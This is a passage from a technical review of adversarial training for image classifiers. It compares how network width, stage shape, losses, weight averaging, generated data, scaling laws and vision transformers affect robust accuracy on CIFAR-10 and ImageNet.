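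*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains this by separately measuring the two things that the TRADES loss rewards, which are right answers on clean images and unchanged answers under attack. The paper calls the second "perturbation stability" and defines it as the share of images whose answer stays the same under any allowed change. Wrong answers count too, so a network that answers "frog" for every image is perfectly stable even though most of its answers are wrong.

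They trained 34-layer WideResNets of three widths with TRADES, varied the penalty weight β, and tested them with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Width | β | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
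| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At β = 6, the usual value, wider networks are more accurate but less stable, and the widest is no more robust than the one half its width. A larger β restores stability but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. With the best β for each width, all three networks have a stability of about 72%, and the wider ones are more robust because they classify more clean images correctly.

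Wu and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the drop in stability. If L is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise near an image, an attacker who can change the image by ε can raise the loss by at most εL. They prove that L grows no faster than √(mH), where m is the width of the network and H its depth, so making the network four times as wide doubles the limit. The proof doesn't establish that wide WideResNets must be less stable, because it gives only an upper limit and covers fully connected networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The paper's estimates of L during adversarial training are better evidence, since they were generally larger for the wider networks.

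Searching for the best β on a wide network is slow, because every value needs a full training run. Their alternative, "width adjusted regularization", does the search on a thin network and records the ratio ζ between the clean loss and the TRADES penalty at the end of training. While the wide network trains, the program adjusts β to keep that ratio about the same:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\!\Big(\beta + 0.1\Big(\zeta-\frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{penalty}}\Big),\,0\Big)$$

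If the network becomes less stable, the penalty grows, the ratio drops below ζ, and β rises. For the WRN-34-10, β ended at 16.43, close to the 18 found by manual search, and the procedure took 50 GPU-hours instead of 192. Under AutoAttack the network reached 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Wu and colleagues also lowered the learning rate on a different schedule to reduce overfitting, so the adjustment to β may not account for the full 1.65 points.

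This could be why size added so little in Huang, Lu and colleagues' runs, which used β = 6 at every size. But the record WRN-94-16 is deep and wide, and its developers used a β of only 5. So a larger β is evidently not essential when a network trains on hundreds of millions of generated images, though it might still improve the result.

### Where to put depth and width

A WideResNet has three stages, each a group of residual blocks. The first works at the full 32-by-32 resolution, and the next two each halve the height and width of the feature map and double the number of channels. Most of the parameters are therefore in the last stage. In the standard WRN-34-10, every stage has five blocks and the same width multiplier.

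Huang, Wang and colleagues tested this even division by adversarially training networks with all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage. The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine blocks in the first stage, seven in the second and one in the third. It had about half the parameters of the standard network, which ranked 45th. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than others with over 80 million.

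Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it. Reducing the stage's width multiplier from 10 to 4 left the network with 17 million parameters and raised the network's robust accuracy, but removing the stage altogether lowered robust accuracy by two points. Huang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the last stage strongly affects how sharply the output responds to the input because it is closest to the output, while the early stages need capacity to fit the attacked images.

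Doubling all the widths of the narrowed network gives the WRN-34-R, with 68 million parameters. Trained with TRADES, it reached 53.46% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.83% for a WRN-34-12 with 66 million. But the WRN-34-R also needs more computation, because its wide early stages work at high resolution. According to Huang, Lu and colleagues' figures, it needs 19.1 billion operations per image, twice as many as the WRN-34-12. In their own runs, it was only 0.60 points better than a WRN-46-14 that needs 18.6 billion. So the design improves robustness, but by much less than the original comparison suggests.

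Huang, Lu and colleagues looked for a rule for using computation well. They trained networks with 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths. The best networks had depths in the ratio 2:2:1 and width multipliers in the ratio 2:2.5:1, so the last stage was again the smallest. They then varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed amount of computation. Robustness peaked when the number of blocks was about 70% of the sum of blocks and width multipliers, and fell quickly above that.

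Their smallest network, for example, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with multipliers of 5, 7 and 3. The blocks total 35 and the multipliers 15, so the blocks' share of the combined total is 70%. The same calculation gives 29% for a WRN-28-10 and 41% for a WRN-70-16, which suggests that the standard networks are too wide for their depth. The WRN-82-8, which is third in the CIFAR-10 ranking, has a share of 62%. Gowal, Qin and colleagues also found that adding depth improved robustness more than adding width for the same training time. Their WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 each took about five hours to train, and the deeper WRN-46-15 was 0.96 points more robust without external images and 0.66 points more robust with them.

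*RobArch* (2023), a study of networks with four stages, likewise reports that networks are more robust when depth increases from stage to stage and then drops sharply in the last one. It also found that combining the settings that each worked best on their own did not produce a better network, so the gains from rules found in separate experiments may not add up.

### Redesigning the blocks

Huang, Lu and colleagues also changed the blocks. A "bottleneck" block reduces the number of channels, applies 3-by-3 filters, and then restores the channels, instead of applying the filters twice at full width. In a network the size of a WRN-70-16, this change raised accuracy under a 40-step attack from 54.52% to 55.07%. Dividing the filters into parallel groups raised it to 55.53%, and feeding the output of one group into the next raised it to 56.94%.

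The last change used squeeze-and-excitation, a module that averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to compute a multiplier for every channel. It usually helps in ordinary training, but here it reduced robustness. Huang, Lu and colleagues suspected that it suppressed or amplified some channels too strongly, so they added the module's input back to its output. With this correction, accuracy rose to 57.78%.

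The RobustResNet family combines the new block with the rule for depth and width. Without added images, the largest network in the family reached 56.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.80% for a WRN-70-16, which needs about the same computation and has nearly twice as many parameters. The smallest reached 54.42% with about an eighth of the WRN-70-16's computation.

The advantage was smaller with external images and a stronger training recipe. The smallest RobustResNet reached 63.70%, 0.90 points above the WRN-28-10 from Gowal, Qin and colleagues. Without external images, its lead over a WRN-28-10 had been 2.76 points. RobustBench lists the paper's WideResNet-A4 with external images at 65.79%, about the same as the 2020 WRN-70-16 at 65.87%. The paper also reports 61.1% without any added images, which would be well above the best network in the ranking trained without them, but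 RobustBench has no entry for this result.

Peng and colleagues' *Robust Principles* (2023) is the best test of network design at the top of the ranking. Its networks use a recommended range of depths and widths, begin with ordinary convolutional filters instead of cutting the image into patches, and include squeeze-and-excitation modules and a smooth activation function. The paper reports gains of one to three points across several training methods and network sizes. For the largest network with 50 million EDM images, however, robust accuracy rises only 0.38 points, from 70.69% for the plain WRN-70-16 to 71.07%, and clean accuracy is almost identical. This is weak evidence that the design helps at this scale, because the difference is 38 test images and comes from one network of each kind.

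### Training details

**Weight averaging.** Many recipes test the running average of the weights instead of the latest weights. After each update, the program sets

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

where θ is the current set of weights and θ′ the average. With τ = 0.995, the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Gowal, Qin and colleagues raised a WRN-28-10 from 50.80% to 52.31% this way, using the best of nine values of τ. The averaged network also stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, which makes it easier to stop training at a good moment. With external images, the gain was 0.73 points at τ = 0.995, but τ = 0.999 gave a result more than a point worse than no averaging. RobustBench lists a larger gain for the WRN-34-R with external images, from 61.56% to 62.54%.

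**Adversarial weight perturbation.** *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(w+v,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

The program first attacks the images as usual. It then finds a small change to the weights that increases the loss on those attacked images, limiting the change in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights, removes the shift, and applies the update. Because a small shift raises the loss steeply when the weights are in a narrow valley, training favours flatter regions, where the gap between training and test robustness tends to be smaller. Gowal, Qin and colleagues suspect that weight averaging already has much the same effect.

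**Smooth activation functions.** The standard activation, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. SiLU, also called Swish, removes the jump by multiplying each value by a number that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the value increases. Researchers who favour smooth functions argue that these functions give better gradients for both attacking the images and updating the weights.

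Smooth activation functions do not always beat ReLU. Gowal, Qin and colleagues found that SiLU beat ReLU by 0.60 points without external images and 1.13 with them, but two other smooth functions, softplus and ELU, did worse than ReLU in both cases. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that ReLU was usually as good or better in short, basic training runs, but SiLU was clearly better in 400-epoch runs with weight averaging. The smooth functions worked well only when the researchers exempted the normalisation layers' parameters from weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at each update.

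**Label smoothing and weight decay.** Label smoothing has no consistent effect. Gowal, Qin and colleagues saw no clear pattern when they applied it to the original labels, and every setting they tried on pseudo-labels lowered robust accuracy, but with EDM images it raised robust accuracy by half a point. Weight decay matters much more. Turning it off lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 5.06 points, about twice what Gowal, Qin and colleagues gained by moving to their largest network.

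### The loss

TRADES is the most useful change to the loss that researchers have tested under controlled conditions. Gowal, Qin and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training, stopping both early, and found TRADES ahead by 1.11 points without external images and 1.04 with them. Rice and colleagues had argued that ordinary adversarial training does just as well as TRADES when stopped early.

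They also show why comparing losses requires strong attacks. The MART loss gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. A WRN-70-16 trained with MART and external images scored 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack, which would have looked like a large improvement in 2020. Under their stronger combination of attacks, the same network scored 60.63%.

*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) revises the penalty in TRADES. The paper shows that this KL penalty gives the same gradients as the sum of two simpler terms. The first takes the difference in raw score between each pair of classes and penalizes the squared change in that difference between the clean and attacked images. The second is a cross-entropy with the clean prediction as the target. The first term gives more weight to pairs of classes to which the network assigns high probability for that image. These weights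 are misleading if the network is wrong about the image, so the revised loss computes them from the network's average prediction for images of the same class.

For WRN-34-10s trained without added images, robust accuracy was 53.08% with TRADES, 56.17% with adversarial weight perturbation and 57.09% with the decoupled loss. The gains are much smaller with generated images. The decoupled loss raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million images from 67.31% to 67.73%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million images, it raised robust accuracy from 38.83% to 39.18% and clean accuracy from 72.58% to 73.85%.

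### Which improvements add to the effect of more data?

The next table shows the gain in robust accuracy from each change on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The added images are external unless marked otherwise.

| Change | Without added images | With added images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 0.60 | 1.13 |
| Weight averaging | 1.51 | 0.73 |
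| WRN-34-R instead of WRN-34-12 | 1.63 | 0.60 |
| Width adjusted regularization | 1.65 | 0.49 |
| Smallest RobustResNet instead of WRN-28-10 | 2.76 | 0.90 |
| CutMix | 3.06 | 0.00 (1 million DDPM) |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 3.09 | 0.51 |
| Decoupled KL loss | 4.01 | 0.42 (20 million EDM) |

The rows for TRADES, SiLU, weight averaging and the WRN-34-R are more reliable because the same group trained both networks in each comparison. The rows for width adjusted regularization, weight perturbation and the decoupled loss compare networks from different papers, and the network size sometimes differs between the two columns. The baselines with added images also tend to be newer and to include weight averaging and other improvements, so a new method has less to add. The gains therefore shrink because of better training recipes as well as more data.

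CutMix, weight averaging and weight perturbation all reduce robust overfitting, but half a million generated images are enough to eliminate almost all of it, which leaves these methods little to correct. TRADES mainly changes the balance between accuracy and stability, and SiLU mainly improves the gradients, which may be why their gains did not shrink.

Researchers who propose a new loss often test it without added images, which they regard as the fairer comparison. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, call this the conventional assumption. They studied images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual ε can turn into errors. Weakening the training attack on these images had almost no effect on a ResNet-18's robustness and could improve its clean accuracy. Their training method builds on this finding and adds a term that encourages predictions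 to change gradually between attacked versions of an image. They report that it improves both accuracy and robustness on networks up to a WRN-28-10. The finding may well be useful, but the other methods in the table show that a gain measured when training on 50,000 images can predict little about a large network trained on tens of millions.

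## With a fixed compute budget, should one enlarge the network or the dataset?

A larger network needs more compute for every training step, so on a fixed budget it has to train on fewer images. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 and concluded that Wang, Pang and colleagues, who held the previous record for an unmodified WideResNet, had used too large a network. A WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, was almost a point more robust than the earlier WRN-70-16, which has 267 million parameters. When the generated images are poor, however, the larger network is the better choice.

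### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of data it trains on. Researchers fit it to many small and medium training runs, then use it to plan runs that are too expensive to repeat. The method comes from research on language models, and Bartoldson and colleagues took much of their version from the 2022 study behind the language model Chinchilla. That study found that as the compute budget increases, network size and training data should grow at about the same rate.

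They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on images from seven generator settings with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Each of the 238 runs used between 5 million and 100 million images, with a maximum of 30 million for three of the generator settings. Nearly every image appeared only once in a run, so "more data" in this study means longer training on new images.

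AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many networks, so they measured the TRADES loss (β = 5) on test images after a 40-step PGD attack. This loss also counts errors on clean images. Accuracy under the PGD attack tends to be about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack.

Their main formula is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of images processed. (This β is an exponent and has nothing to do with the β in TRADES.) The size term, A/N^α, is the loss that a larger network would remove. The data term, B′/D^β, is the loss that more images would remove. E′ is a floor that remains however large the network and dataset become.

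The quality of the generated images enters through B′ and E′:

$$B'=B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. Worse images raise the floor because ε is positive. They also shrink the data term because ζ is negative, so adding more of them helps less.

The exponents are small, so both terms shrink slowly. Halving the size term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images.

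### Three ways to fit the law

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the data in three ways to check that their conclusions didn't depend on the choice of formula.

The simplest method, called the "envelope" method, is to plot every network's loss during training against the compute it has used so far, and pick out the lowest loss at each level of compute. The network sizes and image counts at these points show how the best choice changes as the budget grows. This method assumes no formula for the loss, but it works for only one image generator at a time and sets no lower limit on the loss, so it cannot predict how better images would change the loss or where progress would stop.

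To fit the formula above, they first estimated A, B, E, α and β from 40 runs with their best generator (FID 1.65). They then held these values fixed and estimated ζ and ε from runs with three EDM settings (FIDs 1.82, 2.48 and 6.79).

The formula fits poorly when the worst images (FID 35.54) are included, so they also tried one with a "data quality bottleneck":

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\text{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E'$$

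As D grows, B/D goes to zero but the quality part stays the same, so the data term can't fall below (Q · FID)^κ. With the fitted constants, this limit is about 0.07 for the best generator and 0.43 for the worst, so adding more images from the worst generator soon stops helping. This version fits the runs from all seven settings at once.

The formula without the bottleneck also accurately predicted the loss for two generator settings that were not used to fit it. The first, PFGM++, was an easy test because its FID of 1.76 is close to those of the best generators in the fit. The accurate prediction for the second, EDM with six denoising steps, is better evidence that the formula captures the effect of image quality, because that setting's FID of 14.26 is about twice the worst value in the fit.

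For good images, the network and the number of images should grow at similar rates according to all three methods. The best network size grows as compute to the power 0.56 under the envelope method and 0.48 under the main formula. The methods' predictions diverge at budgets far beyond those tested. For PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, tens of thousands of times the compute of any run used in the fit, the envelope method predicts a loss of 0.50 and the other two predict 0.61 and 0.63.

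### Splitting one budget

A language model needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each piece of text it trains on. Bartoldson and colleagues found that adversarial training of a WideResNet needs far more:

$$\text{compute}\approx 7822\times N\times D$$

This was within 1% of the measured compute throughout their runs. The number is large for two reasons. A convolutional network applies each filter at many positions in the image, so one forward pass takes about 290 operations per parameter. And each adversarial training step takes as much compute as 27 forward passes.

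The earlier WRN-70-16 had 267 million parameters and processed about 100 million images. At 7,822 operations per parameter per image, its training took about 7,822 × 267 million × 100 million, or 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters can process 267/79 times as many images, or about 338 million.

The next table shows the formula's results for several ways of allocating this budget, with an FID of 1.65. The last column converts loss into accuracy under Bartoldson and colleagues' PGD attack, using a straight line they fitted.

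| Parameters | Images processed | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 267 million | 100 million | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.733 | 70.8% |
| 93 million | 287 million | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 79 million | 338 million | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.728 | 71.2% |
| 20 million | 1,335 million | 0.118 | 0.060 | 0.739 | 70.3% |

For the largest network, most of the avoidable loss comes from having too few images. Doubling either the network or the number of images would double the compute needed for training, but doubling the images would add about 1.2 points of accuracy and doubling the network only about 0.7. This network is therefore too large for its compute budget. The smallest network is too small for its budget.

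The best split is the one at which doubling the network and doubling the dataset would help equally. With the published constants, this gives a network of about 93 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues used unrounded values and chose the WRN-82-8, which has 79 million. The difference hardly matters because the predicted loss barely changes in this range. For the same reason, using a network nearly three times too large lowered the earlier record by only about 0.4 points according to the formula, though rounding in the constants could easily change that figure by a few tenths of a point.

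### How image quality changes the split

If the images are worse, each new one removes less loss, while a larger network helps as much as before. The best split therefore moves towards a larger network and fewer images. For the same budget of 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations, the formula gives:

| FID | Floor E′ | Best network size | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect images) | 0.48 | 52 million | 513 million |
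| 1.65 | 0.56 | 93 million | 287 million |
| 6.79 | 0.67 | 177 million | 151 million |
| 14.26 | 0.74 | 264 million | 101 million |

So the earlier WRN-70-16 was almost exactly the right size for images with an FID of 14.26, but the EDM images it was trained on had a much better FID.

In the main formula, the quality of the generated images changes the best network size at a given budget but not how fast that size grows with the budget. The envelope method suggests that quality changes both. With the worst images, ten times the compute should go to a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With PFGM++ images, the factors are about 3.6 and 2.7. A researcher who switches to a better generator would therefore have to work out the best split again.

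### Testing the prediction

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained new networks within the size range their methods recommended. In most of these runs, they used one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones.

| Network | Parameters | Training compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (earlier record) | 267 million | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WRN-82-8 | 79 million | about the same | 93.11% | 71.59% |
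| WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The WRN-82-8 is a demanding test of the formula because it has fewer than 100 million parameters and trained on more than 10 million good images. Bartoldson and colleagues had left all such networks out of the fit because the smallest of them did worse than the formula predicted, although putting the excluded runs back changed the constants little. The WRN-82-8 still beat the larger network by 0.90 points, about twice what the formula predicts.

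Some of that gain probably has other causes. The new run used images from three generators, two of them slightly better than the EDM behind the earlier record, and repeated its images less often. The WRN-82-8 is also deeper for its width, which Huang, Lu and colleagues had found to improve robustness, and the formula does not include shape. The best evidence that the split between network size and data matters is that, among the networks Bartoldson and colleagues trained at this budget, the larger ones had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues also matched the earlier record with 20% less training compute.

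The record WRN-94-16 scored higher because of a larger compute budget as well as a better split. Its training processed 500 million images, drawn from the real images and 300 million different generated ones, and used about seven times as much compute as the WRN-82-8. Its score was 2.12 points higher. The formula predicts a gain of about 2.5, so it was also roughly right about the effect of a larger budget. For this budget, the main formula alone gives a smaller network, with about 240 million parameters and 770 million images, but the envelope method gives larger networks.

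Another network trained on 300 million generated images, using each once, and no real ones. It reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy. A classifier can therefore beat the earlier record without training on real photographs, although the generators that made its images were trained on them. No matching run differs only in including real images, so this result doesn't show whether adding them would help.

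### Training a smaller network for longer

Training happens once, but a larger network uses more compute every time it classifies an image. The best split for training is therefore not always the best overall, and it can make sense to train a network smaller than the recommended size on more images until it reaches the same loss.

To find how much extra training compute the smaller network needs, Bartoldson and colleagues set the predicted losses of the two networks equal. Halving the network raises the size term, and training on about 2.2 times as many images lowers the data term by the same amount. Training then takes 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 times the original compute, but each classification takes half as much. For the 93-million-parameter network in the example above, the compute saved would equal the extra training compute after about 1.5 billion classifications.

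Shrinking the network further quickly increases the training compute needed. According to the same formula, a network a quarter of the recommended size would need nearly twice as much. Below about a twentieth of the recommended size, the size term alone is larger than the original network's size and data terms combined, so no amount of data could make up the difference. In practice the limit is probably higher than a twentieth, because the smallest networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicts.

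Memory is another reason to prefer the smaller network, since a WRN-82-8 has less than a third as many weights as a WRN-70-16.

### What compute buys when data is limited

Most researchers cannot train on hundreds of millions of generated images. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, studied what additional compute adds when the dataset is small. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. These covered every combination of the following options:

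- four WideResNets, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16
- ordinary adversarial training or TRADES
- two activation functions
- 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 attack steps
- 100 epochs, or 400 epochs with weight averaging
- no generated images, or one million from DDPM

They divided the range of training compute into 19 intervals and took the network with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in each. They then fitted a curve in which accuracy is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.01. On this curve, at 60% robust accuracy, ten times the compute would add only about 1.4 points. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

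The estimate is rough, since compute explained about three quarters of the variation in the best accuracies (R² = 0.76) and the exponent has only one significant figure. Debenedetti and colleagues also could not reproduce an important earlier result. Gowal and colleagues reported 63.58% for a WRN-70-16 trained with a million DDPM images, but Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% with the same setup and 60.14% with their best network. They checked their code and settings without finding the cause, and concluded that the method may be sensitive to small changes in training. Another possible cause is an incomplete recipe, since the two papers that report 63.58% give different training lengths.

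If this shortfall affected all runs equally, correcting it would not change the exponent. But the compute in the study spans only a factor of about 100, so if the shortfall mainly affected the runs that used the most compute, correcting it could more than double the exponent.

The two studies are hard to compare mainly because Debenedetti and colleagues used most of their additional compute for larger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same images. Their exponent therefore doesn't describe what happens when additional compute also goes to new images. They found that accuracy rose faster with compute when training included generated images, and that network size then mattered more. They recommended better ways of generating and using extra data, and Bartoldson and colleagues' results support this advice.

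The studies agree that the return on compute is low even when the data grows too. If accuracy is proportional to compute to the power 0.01, using seven times the WRN-82-8's compute should raise accuracy from 71.59% to about 73.0%. The WRN-94-16 reached 73.71%, which is only slightly higher than this estimate. Both groups conclude that more compute alone will not solve the problem, and in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images.

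### Other networks and datasets

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their laws only to WideResNets on CIFAR-10, and suggested testing them with vision transformers on ImageNet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, did not fit a scaling law, but they did vary network size, data and training length on ImageNet. ViT-H has about twice as many parameters as ViT-L. ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet dataset, and ImageNet-21K is a larger collection of about 13 million photographs. The accuracies are for a 20-step PGD attack:

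| Network | Dataset | Images processed | Compute relative to first row | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet-1K | 294 million | 1.0 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-1K | 294 million | 3.4 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K added | 294 million | 1.0 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K added | 827 million | 2.0 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K added | 827 million | 4.8 | 60.5% |

On ImageNet-1K, replacing ViT-L with the larger ViT-H more than tripled the compute and improved robustness by 0.2 points. Adding new photographs to ViT-L's training set improved it by 1.4 points at no extra compute, and training for longer on the larger set added another 2.2. With both changes, ViT-H was a further 2.2 points more robust than ViT-L. The comparison between networks isn't exact, because the ViT-H runs used a stronger attack in the first phase of training and, on the larger set, smaller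 images. Still, the ViT-L trained for longer on more data was 3.4 points more robust than the ViT-H trained without the new photographs, and took about 40% less compute to train. This fits the CIFAR-10 finding that a large network needs a large dataset to justify its extra compute.

Some evidence also comes from text classifiers. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on language-model classifiers and found that the compute needed to push an attack's success rate below 10% grew as network size to the power 0.60. Since the compute per training example rises roughly in proportion to network size, the larger classifiers needed fewer examples but more compute overall.

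Bartoldson and colleagues' D combines the number of different images with the length of training, so their law cannot separate the two effects. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, separated them for another kind of robust network, whose output can never change by more than its input does. This property lets them prove robustness to changes up to a given Euclidean length, here 36/255. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and doubled the number of epochs whenever they halved the number of images, to keep compute constant. Each doubling of the dataset added about five percentage points of provable robust accuracy. Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the gains shrank as training went on.

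They suggest a simple reason each doubling of the training set might add about the same amount. Suppose that whether a network classifies a test image correctly depends mainly on the few training images most like it. When there are already n training images, the chance that a new one is among those few is roughly proportional to 1/n. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 images would then add roughly as many useful images as going from 20,000 to 40,000.

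Prach and Lampert also added as many as a million generated images, and accuracy kept rising. But when the network size was fixed, the gains from further images eventually shrank, as Bartoldson and colleagues' formula would predict for a network too small for its data.

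## Can vision transformers beat wide residual networks on CIFAR?

In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 for a ViT-L/2, a vision transformer with 302 million parameters, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. (This is not the Wu group that studied network width.) The score is 1.26 points above the WRN-94-16's 73.71%. But most of the transformer's gain over earlier WideResNets came from training it five times as long, and it took about 1.5 times as much compute to train as the WRN-94-16, so the higher score alone doesn't show that the transformer is a better design.

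### Why small datasets were a problem

A convolutional filter covers a few neighbouring pixels, which builds in the assumption that nearby parts of an image are related. A vision transformer can relate any patch to any other from its first layer, so it has to learn from examples which patches are related. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got excellent results with vision transformers only after pre-training on large datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is too few even for adversarially trained convolutional networks.

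In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), Mo, Wu and colleagues adversarially trained ViT-B, a base-size transformer, on CIFAR-10 from random weights. After 40 epochs its robust accuracy was only about 30% even on the training images, so it was underfitting. Starting from weights pre-trained on ImageNet with ordinary, non-adversarial training raised robust accuracy on the test images by about 16 points. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly ten times as many images, was no better.

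Even with pre-training, training ViT-B failed unless Mo and colleagues clipped the gradients, shrinking any whose length exceeded 1. Without clipping, the gradients exploded at the start and ViT-B ended at 10% accuracy, the same as guessing. With clipping, it reached 48.33%. Clipping made almost no difference to convolutional networks.

They also weakened the training attack for the first few epochs, in two ways. One method randomly ignores attention modules when computing the attack's gradient. An attention module A adds its output to its input z, so the gradient passing back through it has the factor ∂A/∂z + 1. The method replaces this with u · ∂A/∂z + 1, where u is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, and p falls steadily from 1 to 0 during the warm-up. The other method removes the perturbation from a random share of the patches, and this share also falls from 1 to 0. Together, the two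 methods raised ViT-B from 49.06% to 50.03%. The gain was much larger for ConViT-B, a transformer with a built-in preference for nearby patches, which went from 34.21% to 49.33%.

These fixes made transformers trainable but not competitive on CIFAR. A ResNet-50 with 22.5 million parameters reached 49.02% in the same study, while a Swin transformer with 27.5 million reached 43.98%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, the Swin transformer led by more than ten points. Mo and colleagues suspected that the low resolution of CIFAR images was part of the problem.

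Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, got better results by making the pre-training adversarial too. They used XCiT, a transformer whose attention operates between feature channels instead of between patches. They trained it adversarially on ImageNet at ε = 8/255, adapted its first layers to 32-by-32 images, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR for 20 epochs with TRADES. The largest version, XCiT-L12, reached 57.58% on CIFAR-10 and 35.08% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 score would have been second in the ranking at the time.

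Their control experiment with the smaller XCiT-S12 on CIFAR-10 shows how much depended on the ImageNet photographs:

| Training of XCiT-S12 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 300 epochs | 82.84% | 39.49% |
| CIFAR-10 plus generated images | 80.01% | 47.88% |
| Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 90.06% | 56.14% |

Generated images raised robust accuracy about half as much as pre-training did, and they lowered clean accuracy. Even XCiT-L12, pre-trained on over a million ImageNet photographs, was only 0.44 points more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained on the CIFAR-10 images alone. In April 2026, XCiT-L12 ranked 44th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

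### Training a transformer on 50 million generated images

Wu and colleagues kept most of the recipe that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used for the WRN-70-16, including the TRADES loss, the same 50 million EDM images and the 80% share of generated images. They describe no pre-training on photographs. They replaced the network with a standard vision transformer in two sizes, ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters) and the larger ViT-L/2. Instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser for WideResNets, they used Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses gradients only to choose the direction.

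To see how much the transformer relied on generated images, they trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs with different mixtures and tested it with a 40-step PGD attack:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
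| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

These robust accuracies were measured with a PGD attack and are not comparable with those in the ranking. ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% under AutoAttack even after training for twice as many epochs, so its robust accuracy is at least two points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

The 17-point gap between the first row and the best one probably overstates the benefit of generated images. Wu and colleagues did not stop training early, and the network in the first row trained on each real image 1,000 times, long enough for severe robust overfitting. Overfitting probably does not explain the network's low clean accuracy, because it hardly affected clean accuracy in Rice and colleagues' experiments. A WRN-28-10 trained on the same 50,000 images classifies about 84% of clean images correctly, seven points more than the transformer.

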